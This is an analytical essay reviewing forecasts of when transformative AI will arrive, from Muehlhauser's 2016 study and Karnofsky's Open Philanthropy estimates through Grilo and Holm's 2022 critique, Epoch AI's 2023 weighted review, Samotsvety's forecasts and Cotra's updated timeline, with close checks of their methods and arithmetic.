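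After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. AI Impacts' cleaned-up collection of individual predictions contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, and all three are based on extrapolating computing power. So the record shows one period of serious over-optimism about HLMI, which is a weaker reason to discount later forecasts than repeated false alarms would be.

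The study also gives reasons to trust that collection less. About 70% of its predictions (46 of 65) come from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists formed in the 1990s, and 23 from Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012. MIRI had commissioned the search, one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle, and most of the interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. Searchers who knew more machine learning researchers might have found quite different predictions, and Muehlhauser came across several that the collection had missed.

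Muehlhauser also asked whether the early hype would have fooled him. He thinks it might have if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked with optimists like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He thinks this would have been even more likely after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. He concedes that these claims are hard to credit fully because he knows how the story ended. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises, partly because many forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

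### An interval of 10 to 120 years

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser concludes that we know "very little". The surveys and hardware trends only weakly suggest that HLMI will arrive in the 21st century. His own 70% confidence interval for its arrival was 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135.

Muehlhauser (2015) called this interval both unstable and uncertain, and explained the difference in a footnote. It was unstable because, if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he might say 15 to 90 years or 10 to 150 years instead. It was uncertain because he had no clear method for arriving at the number. A 50% chance of a major European war is uncertain in the same way, unlike a 50% chance of a coin landing heads.

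Muehlhauser also doesn't say how the 30% of probability outside the interval is split between the two sides, which a planner would want to know. If the split is the usual 15% each, he gave HLMI a 15% chance of arriving by 2025, which is high given that he confidently predicted it would not. If he gave it almost no chance of arriving by then, nearly 30% must lie after 2135. He doesn't give a median that would settle this.

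A reader also cannot trace the interval back to the evidence. The original review was less critical of hardware trends and did not cover the history of forecasts. By July 2016, Muehlhauser had come to rate the trends lower as evidence and had added the findings of his historical study, but the interval did not change. It may have been so wide that neither revision affected it. But he had noticed in conversation that when he changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely moved, and he suspected that this might be true of his own forecasts too.

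### Karnofsky's 10%

In May 2016 Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made the much more definite claim that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also find a chance of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would find at least 1%.

Karnofsky's claim does not follow from Muehlhauser's interval. If 15% of the probability falls before 2025, the chance of HLMI by 2036 is well above 10%. If almost none falls before 2025 and the 70% is spread evenly over the next 110 years, the chance is only about 7%. TAI is easier to reach than HLMI, which would raise either figure by an unknown amount. The review was compatible with Karnofsky's claim. He said that surveys and trends alone would not justify it, but that he would have thought "quite differently" if the surveys had put the 10%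 date much later, or if brain-like computing power had clearly been several decades away.

Karnofsky's main reason came from long discussions with three friends who were early-career AI researchers: Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. A central question was whether transformative AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had made the second possibility more plausible. Between 2010 and 2015 it had helped cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 28.2% to 3.6%, below a trained human's 5.1%, and similar methods had worked for speech and the board game Go. Karnofsky thought one to three more advances of this breadth might be enough.

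The three advisers and three other researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not. The list did not look especially long, many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' own probability estimates were 10% or more.

An argument that no obstacles are visible depends on researchers' ability to see them. Minsky and Simon had not seen the obstacles they faced, and Karnofsky admits that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. He replies that researchers have been fairly cautious since the 1970s. That is a good defence of the field as a whole, but his figure came from six people he had not chosen as a representative sample. He looked for critics, and by the time he announced his plans he had spoken to 25 of the 35 researchers he had approached.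 He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, although a few prominent people who might have been sceptical declined to talk. He did not expect to convince outsiders, because the list of problems was unpublished and the conversations were confidential.

### What the decision required

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years to justify making AI risk a major priority for 2016. He argued that the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's US policy work that they outweighed the 90% chance of the technology not arriving in that time. Philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field, so he regarded a 20-year horizon as urgent. His argument doesn't depend on a median date, so even a vague review could support a definite decision. Had the chance of transformative AI within 20 years been negligible,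 Karnofsky would still have funded work on AI risk, but as a less urgent priority.

Open Philanthropy had already contributed $1,186,000 to a research competition that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, announced in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its larger commitment in 2016 was mainly of senior staff time. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, put that year's grants for AI risk at about $11 million out of more than $100 million. Half of the AI money, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and about $2 million went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Pandemic preparedness and criminal justice reform each received roughly twice as much as AI.

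## Open Philanthropy's 2021 overview of arguments and expert views

Karnofsky's 2016 claim rested on private evidence, so outsiders had little to criticise. He later recalled that when Open Philanthropy put its main ideas to AI researchers and economists, it could not state them precisely enough to give anyone "a fair chance to shoot it down". Over the next few years, its staff wrote technical reports that others could examine. In September 2021, Karnofsky condensed these reports and a few outside sources into the overview *AI Timelines*.

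Karnofsky estimated that TAI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. The first estimate has the same 10% floor and 2036 end date as the 2016 claim, although five of the 20 years had passed. He now described TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He had in mind systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

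### The inputs

Three of Karnofsky's sources give probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI: the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors. Two more are about economic growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) extrapolates the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. The rest are Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts, a report on the brain's computation that Cotra had used, and two philosophical essays on whether the present is an unusually important time.

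| Question | Source | What Karnofsky took from it |
|---|---|---|
| What do AI researchers expect? | 2016 survey | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, but much later dates when the wording differs |
| When could someone afford to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks? | Cotra, with the report on the brain | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100 |
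| What would one expect from the length and scale of past efforts alone? | Davidson's priors | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 |
| Does economics rule out a sudden acceleration? | Roodman; Davidson's growth report | The long-run trend implies explosive growth by 2043–2065, and economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century |
| Have AI forecasters always promised too much? | Muehlhauser | The hype peaked in 1956–1973, and people often exaggerate it |
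| How likely is any one century to be the most important? | Two essays | This century looks special even before one considers AI |

The survey figures come from the question about high-level machine intelligence. Karnofsky mentions the much later dates for full automation of labor but does not factor them into his numbers. Davidson's growth report gives both results from the same survey, with a probability by 2080 of about 60% for high-level machine intelligence and about 30% for full automation of labor.

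### A burden of proof

Karnofsky uses only the survey and the biological anchors to estimate when TAI will arrive. He uses the other sources to answer the objection that his claims are too wild to believe. In a companion post, he suggests that people usually react this way because some simple way of looking at things makes the claim seem improbable. For example, if a founder expects their startup to become the next Google, one can point to the huge number of startups that never did. That base rate sets a burden of proof, which the founder may be able to meet with better evidence. Karnofsky then asks how heavy the burden is for TAI.

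The heaviest version concerns the broader thesis of Karnofsky's blog series, that this may be the most important century in history. He gives this a probability of 15–30%. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick, because civilization is only about 10,000 years old and, if it ever spreads across the galaxy, could plausibly start within the next 1,000 centuries. That gives each of those centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000, still roughly 100 times too low for his thesis. To support a higher probability, he points out that the economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and that people have been working on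 AI for only a few decades. He doesn't say how much each fact raises the probability.

Davidson's priors set a much lower burden of proof. Karnofsky describes them as lower than his own probabilities, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, where Davidson's figure is 8% and Karnofsky's is more than 10%. But it understates the gap for 2060, where Davidson's best guess is 13% and Karnofsky's is about 50%. Even the upper ends of Davidson's plausible ranges, 25% by 2060 and 35% by 2100, are far below Karnofsky's figures.

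A further reason for doubt is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, with no sign of the acceleration one might expect if TAI were close. Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of TAI by 2036. For later dates, he replies that growth has sped up over the long run. Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to 12,000 years of estimated output and found that the trend leads to infinite output in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Output cannot be infinite, so Roodman treats the result as a sign that the economy is unstable rather than as a forecast.

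Davidson reports that in Roodman's model, the median year in which growth first exceeds 30% a year is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's "2043–2065" therefore seems to leave out the half of the distribution before the median. The model also fits recent history poorly. When Roodman predicted each data point from the earlier ones, output was well above the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and below them for all four values since 1990. In 1960, researchers jokingly published a similar extrapolation in which the world's population became infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

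Davidson explains both the acceleration and its end with a feedback loop. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because people could spend the extra output on more AI systems, which would have more ideas.

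In Davidson's growth report, explosive growth depends on advanced AI, so the report can't also be used to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of over 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then causes explosive growth. For the first figure, he cites the 2016 survey, Cotra's model and his own priors. Treating the growth report as a fourth forecast would count those three twice, so Karnofsky was right to use it only to answer an objection.

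### What equal weights would give

Leaving out the priors is harder to justify, because they do give probabilities for these dates. Karnofsky states no weights, but the table below shows how much the choice matters. It uses Cotra's best guess of 18% for 2036 and an interpolated 55% for 2060.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cotra | 18% | 55% | 80% |
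| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Equal average of all three | 15% | 39% | 57% |
| Average of the survey and Cotra | 19% | 53% | 75% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Weighting the three sources equally lowers the probability by 2060 from about 50% to 39%. The median moves from 2060 to about 2085, assuming the probability rises linearly between the last two dates. Karnofsky's figures are close to the result of giving the priors a weight of 5–15% and splitting the rest evenly between the other two sources. For 2036, the date that mattered most to Open Philanthropy's grant-making, the choice of weights makes little difference, because every combination that includes the survey and Cotra's estimate gives a probability above 10%.

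Davidson meant his probabilities as a starting point to be updated on other evidence, so taking an equal average is also the wrong way to use them. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that TAI will arrive by a given date by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely we would be to see it if TAI were coming by then than if it were not. Raising the probability of TAI by 2060 from 13% to 50% means raising the odds from 0.15 to 1, a factor of nearly 7. Raising the probability of TAI by 2100 from 20% to two thirds takes a factor of 8.

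The survey and Cotra's model might be evidence of that strength, but Karnofsky doesn't argue that they are. He even says there are signs that AI researchers aren't "thinking too hard about the matter". Davidson's priors also account for growth in computation, so they already include part of what Cotra's model adds. A low starting point always lowers the result of a Bayesian calculation, whereas a base rate used only as a threshold has no effect on an estimate that has passed it.

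### The red-team of 2022

Nine months after the overview appeared, Grilo and Holm (2022) looked for faults in it in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a competition for constructive criticism. They first made their own readings of the probabilities in the three numerical sources, which came within about five percentage points of Karnofsky's. They then fitted a smooth curve to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, and averaged the curves. They weighted each curve in inverse proportion to its variance, so a forecast that spread its probability over a longer period counted for less. The weights were 65% for Cotra, 30% for the survey and 5% for Davidson's priors.

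The combined curve reached 19% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100, and Grilo and Holm concluded that Karnofsky's forecast seemed reasonable. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the method gives more weight to forecasts with smaller variance. That makes sense for independent measurements of one quantity, where a smaller variance means a smaller error. Here, the variance reflects how uncertain each forecaster is about the date, and a confident forecaster can be wrong. Davidson's priors leave 80% of the probability after 2100, so their curve inevitably has a huge variance and gets a tiny weight. The method therefore assumes that these priors deserve little weight, which is the assumption that most needed testing.

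Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is higher than all the fitted curves, which range from 11% to 42%. Grilo and Holm attribute this to the curves, which are least accurate far from the two dates used to fit them. Their explanation has some support, since the survey's curve gives 41% for 2060 while the survey itself gives 49%. Applying Grilo and Holm's weights to the sources' own figures instead gives about 51% for 2060, close to Karnofsky's 50%.

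Grilo and Holm also pointed out uncertainty that Karnofsky's table leaves out. Cotra considered any probability from 2% to 45% defensible for transformative AI by 2036, and median arrival dates from 2040 to 2090 plausible. Her range for 2036 is wider than the differences between the three sources' best guesses.

They thought Karnofsky's choice of sources balanced brevity and coverage well, although six of the nine documents came from Open Philanthropy itself. They suggested adding AI Impacts' other work, Gruetzemacher's survey and forecasts from Metaculus, but did not check whether these would have changed the result. Metaculus would have made little difference at first, because its median date for AGI was 2055 on the day the overview appeared. By the end of May 2022 the median had moved to 2040, so an overview written then would have had to explain a gap of 20 years.

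Grilo and Holm used the same comparison to address a different worry, that publishing early dates could encourage developers to race and neglect safety. Because Karnofsky's median was later than Metaculus's, they thought his overview was more likely to make people expect TAI later.

They made three main recommendations:

- Karnofsky should define TAI by a list of criteria or a single testable condition, so that people could check the forecast against events.
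- He should explain how he got from the sources to his probabilities, ideally with a weight for each source.
- Someone should find out whether the language barrier had led him to miss research from China.

The weights would have been the most useful, because without them a reader who trusts the survey less than Karnofsky does cannot work out what to believe instead.

### Outside reviews

Outside experts had reviewed four of Open Philanthropy's six reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, and specialists in probability and related subjects reviewed his report on priors. Open Philanthropy published these reviews. Experts also reviewed the report on the brain's computation, but Open Philanthropy was not yet publishing reviews at that time. It did publish notes of conversations with experts, and Grilo and Holm found 23 of them.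 Roodman's and Muehlhauser's reports had no outside review, though much of Roodman's analysis reappears in Davidson's growth report. Karnofsky added the note about Muehlhauser's study after Grilo and Holm asked about it in an earlier draft.

That study would have benefited from a reviewer, because it is Karnofsky's only source on past hype and Muehlhauser himself wondered whether other people would get the same impressions from the same books.

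Grilo and Holm found the reviewers credible based only on who they were, without analysing their reviews. Some of the reviewers had serious objections. Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. The economist Benjamin Jones praised Davidson's growth report for its clarity and balance, but thought growth of 30% a year was "very unlikely".

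Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one starts from. Starting from 0.03% would make the past rise a hundredfold, and by the same logic growth of 300% would have a precedent too. History clearly shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Jones also expected bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Whatever becomes easy to produce becomes cheap, and the economy comes to consist mostly of things that are still hard to produce. AI could therefore excel at many tasks without making the whole economy grow much faster.

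Davidson agreed to rely less on the ratio, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3%. This is a good reason not to rule out 30%, though it doesn't make 30% likely. The disagreement matters for the timelines because Cotra defined TAI as software that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. If Jones is right about bottlenecks, AI could match people at most work and still not meet Cotra's definition.

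### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky said that his estimates neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one, because nobody specialises in forecasting TAI. The work draws on AI, neuroscience, probability theory, growth economics and history, and no job or degree covers them all. He thought it would be a mistake to rely on AI researchers alone, much as one wouldn't rely on solar or oil companies alone to forecast climate change. He also doubted that the subject would suit a university department, since it is more like predicting an election than like political science.

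He then set out a sceptic's case in five steps. First, the claims are too wild. Second, people who think they live in the most important century are usually deluding themselves. Third, the sceptic does not feel able to assess Karnofsky's argument that the burden of proof is light, or his claims about AI. Fourth, the people who discuss these claims are few, similar and insular. Fifth, the sceptic will therefore wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky had felt the first four doubts himself and agreed that the discussion was too insular. He rejected only the last step, for three reasons.

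One reason not to wait for a mature field of experts is that there may not be time. Karnofsky compares the situation to a slower version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis suggests something big is coming but institutions are not used to dealing with it. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not exist, waiting decades for the field to form before cutting emissions would be a bad idea. This is a strong argument for research and cheap precautions, which are worthwhile even at a probability of 10%. It is a weaker argument for costly measures, whose value depends heavily on whether the probability is 10% or 50%.

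Karnofsky also argues that publishing is the best way to find out whether he is wrong, citing the internet adage that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. After Open Philanthropy wrote up its arguments and paid for reviews, he believed the thesis more strongly than before. How much weight that deserves depends on whether the best critics took part, and he concedes that they may have found the idea too silly to engage with. It also depends on how the organisation treats criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complained that when Open Philanthropy later ran a contest for essays that might change its views, all the prize money went to critics who argued for later dates and lower risk. Yudkowsky is not a neutral judge, since he had long thought Open Philanthropy's dates too late. According to a commenter in the same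 discussion, people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously at a private talk in 2018 but insisted on confidentiality for fear of drawing others into AI development, so outsiders could not rebut those views.

Karnofsky's last reason is that people who ignore every claim without a consensus behind it would be among the last to notice if they really were living in the most important century. He accepts some risk of self-delusion to avoid this, and asks readers to investigate as far as they reasonably can before dismissing the idea. But the sceptic had already admitted to not trusting their own judgment on such questions, so their failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there isn't one. Karnofsky offers little beyond the outside reviews to reassure them.

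## Epoch's 2023 review and its weighted averages

Grilo and Holm had asked Karnofsky for a weight for each source. Seven months later, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, published weights for ten forecasts, along with the formulas that combine them. They wrote the review for Epoch AI, and its method is explicit enough to follow like a recipe:

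1. Choose forecasts that come with an explanation and with probabilities.
2. Fit a gamma curve to each one, so that it gives a probability for every year.
3. Ask eight members of staff how much they trust each forecast, and average their answers.
4. Combine the curves using those weights, with one formula for models and another for people's overall judgments.

Epoch AI's review gives two weighted averages, one of the models and one of the judgments, and does not merge them. The average of the models puts the probability of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. The average of the judgments puts it at 25%, 57% and 88% by the same years, with a median of 2045, 44 years earlier.

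### Which forecasts qualified

Epoch AI left out forecasts that came with little explanation, such as the one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI very soon. It also left out Roodman's growth model, which gives no explicit date for AI.

The rule also excluded some evidence for later dates. When Sevilla (2023) announced the review in a forum post, *Literature review of TAI timelines*, a reader, Ozzie Gooen, asked about financial markets, having seen people argue from investors' behaviour that TAI was at least 30 years away. Sevilla replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had turned interest rates into a probability for each year, because that requires assumptions about how fast the economy would grow after TAI. He thought someone could do it and would have liked to see the result.

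Five models and five judgments qualified. Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors are the best known of the models. The judgments are AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the Metaculus AGI forecast as of 11 October 2022 (314 forecasters), Samotsvety's forecast, a personal forecast by Cotra, and Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities. Several of the ten draw on one another, so they are not independent.

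### Insights, emulated brains and economic phases

The other three models are less familiar. The insights-based model, built by a research group called the Median Group, assumes that AGI requires a certain number of discoveries. The group listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the necessary discoveries people have already made. If the share is half, the other half will take as long as the first did, and AGI arrives in about 2100. If it is 90%, AGI is less than nine years away. A user who doesn't know the share has to spread the probability over a huge range of dates, so the model's median falls after the year 3000. Epoch AI points out that progress could be slower than the straight line if people made the easy discoveries first, or faster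 if growing investment speeds up the rest.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) forecasts when someone could scan a human brain and run it as a computer program. This requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner that can capture a whole brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios with random dates for these conditions. In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last condition is met. In most of them, that condition is computing power.

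Epoch AI lists 2064 as this model's median, but Sandberg gives that as the median only "if it ever arrives". In 20% of the scenarios, computers never become powerful enough for brain emulation. Counting those scenarios moves the 50% date to about 2072 and lowers the probability of arrival by 2100 from the 88% that Epoch AI lists to about 70%. The mistake barely affects the review because the model has a weight of only 3%. The staff gave it so little weight because current AI research has little to do with brain emulation, and because the model's projections of computing power had already turned out wrong.

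The phase-transitions model builds on the economist Robin Hanson's division of history into foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about nine times in the foraging phase and seven or eight times in the farming phase. It has already doubled about ten times in the industrial phase, so a new phase soon would not be surprising. But two completed phases are very little data, and the forecast depends heavily on how much one assumes the number of doublings can vary. One reasonable assumption gives about a 14% chance of a new phase within the next two doublings, or roughly 40 years, and another puts the new phase much later. The forecast also depends on the chance that AI would be the cause, which the model's author guessed was about 65%.

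### Averaging the models

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2060 | after 3000 | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation (Sandberg) | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2047 | 2064 | after 2100 | 0.03 |
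| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 2042 | after 2100 | after 3100 | 0.16 |
| **Weighted average** | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 | |

For the weights, each member of staff estimated how likely it was that a model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch AI then took a linear average of the probabilities for each year *t*:

*P*(*t*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₅*P*₅(*t*)

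Here *P*₁(*t*) is the first model's probability of TAI by year *t*, and *w*₁ is its weight. Epoch AI uses this formula because each model starts from different assumptions. If a weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are true, the formula adds up the probabilities of the different ways TAI could arrive by year *t*.

Strictly, averaging the models in this way works only if exactly one of them is right. Daniel Eth, another reader of the forum post, objected that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI rather than a rival theory about the same route. Suppose machine learning has a 78% chance of producing TAI by 2100 and emulation has an independent 70% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 93%, but any average of the two chances is below 78%. Sevilla answered that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already include emulation implicitly. That is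 true of Davidson's priors but not of biological anchors, which has half the weight.

The formula is also a poor fit for Davidson's priors, because they are only a starting point. Giving them a weight of 0.28 means treating them as a complete theory of when AGI will arrive that has a 28% chance of being correct.

Multiplying each model's probability for 2050 by its weight and adding the results gives 23.5 + 3.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.3, or about 29%. Epoch AI reports 27%. The same calculation gives about 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100, while Epoch AI reports 8% and 54%.

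The fitted curves probably explain why the reported averages differ from the hand calculation. Epoch AI lists a model's own figures where available, but averages the gamma curves, which don't pass exactly through those figures. For example, the simplest gamma curve that starts in 2023 and reaches Cotra's 47% in 2050 gives 15% by 2030 and 84% by 2100, well above Cotra's 8% and 78%. The gamma curve that best fits all three points would be too high in 2030 and 2100 and slightly too low in 2050. The reported averages differ from the hand calculation in the same way.

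Two of the average weights are also slightly wrong. The eight individual weights for biological anchors average 0.52, not 0.50, and those for phase transitions average 0.14, not 0.16. Correcting both raises the hand-calculated figure for 2050 by less than one percentage point.

Disagreement among the staff matters far more. These are the individual weights for the models:

| Respondent | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Insights | Brain emulation | Phase transitions | Implied probability by 2050 |
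|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 28% |

The last column applies each person's weights to the models' listed figures. Respondent 3's weights give about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median in the 2060s. Respondent 5's give about 16% by 2050 and only 33% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. Two colleagues who had read the same five models could therefore have medians at least 35 years apart. Epoch AI describes its staff as divided between those who weight inside and outside views equally and those who prefer inside views.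 Respondent 5 gave nearly 80% of the weight to outside-view models and so fits neither group.

For the dates in Epoch AI's table, the choice of formula matters less than the weights, although Epoch AI warns that it matters even more. Applying the geometric mean of odds, the formula Epoch AI chose for judgments, to the models' listed figures instead gives 6% by 2030, 24% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. Only the 2050 figure changes noticeably, and by much less than the gap between Respondents 3 and 5.

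The choice of formula matters more for later dates. If one model gives 99.9% for some distant year and another, with equal weight, gives 40%, the linear average is 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 96%. The linear average stays low as long as any heavily weighted model does, so the models' average doesn't reach 90% until the year 3022.

### Samotsvety's eight forecasts

Samotsvety's forecast received more weight than any other judgment. Samotsvety (2023) prepared it at Epoch AI's request. The team met on 21 January 2023, four days after the review's publication date, and Epoch AI then replaced its older figures with the new ones.

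The milestone was the demanding test described earlier, which a machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. An AI could be enormously valuable to the economy without passing for human, so Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter.

Eight forecasters took part. Their probabilities of AGI ranged from 20% to 40% by 2030 and from 44% to 75% by 2050. Their median arrival dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. The averages were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041.

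In its previous public forecast, Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Going from 32% to about 50% more than doubles the odds, though Samotsvety describes the old figures as "a bit lower". The team had spent more time on the question and on using the latest AI systems, and had seen the applications others were building. Some members still gave substantial weight to sceptical base rates like Davidson's, but the team as a whole had moved towards imagining how progress would go year by year, including what could interrupt it. The forecasters thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there was no conflict over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

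Epoch AI's staff trusted Samotsvety because of its forecasting record. As Samotsvety points out, that record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that are settled within 12 months. The record shows that the group's forecasters are careful and well calibrated about the near future, which is a good reason to prefer them to arbitrary commentators, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell a 50% chance by 2041 from a 50% chance by 2060. Samotsvety also warns that members who find AI important may have been more eager to take part.

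### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. She calculated that going from 15% to 35% requires evidence about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

However, the most important change was to the milestone. In 2020 Cotra imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help to build the rest. If the field were ten years from developing an AI scientist, for example, AI programmers who made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. A system that only does AI research also has less need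 to master unfamiliar skills quickly, so developers might be able to train it with much less computation. An unknown part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from choosing an easier milestone, and not all of the shift applies to the old one.

Other changes concerned the evidence. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it could have stalled, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. She also thought profitable AI products would attract more investment in research than her original trend lines allowed for.

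A few observations pointed the other way. New results suggested that large models need more training data than she had assumed. Writing about four months before the launch of ChatGPT, she was also somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise language models. She took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed or harder to turn into products.

Readers noticed that the new probabilities rose unevenly. Cotra put the 10% date at 2026, so her probability rose by only five percentage points in the four years to 2030, then by 20 in the next six. She agreed that the 10% date looked a bit early and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but Epoch AI's table has 2026. Her probability also rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended this drop by arguing that spending on the largest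 models was rising fast from a low base, and that if the boom ended without producing TAI, the computation available would grow more slowly and so would the probability. A reader replied that this still required her to be oddly sure that the slowdown would come in about 2040.

Cotra called the numbers volatile and described two pressures that might be distorting them. She had an incentive to change her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. She had very rarely heard that they were too early, though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said so.

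Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the revision on a forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. One reader asked him to add the word "median" to the title so that people would not think they were safe until 2040.

### Pooling the judgments

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 | 0.08 |
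| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 | 0.40 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 | 0.17 |
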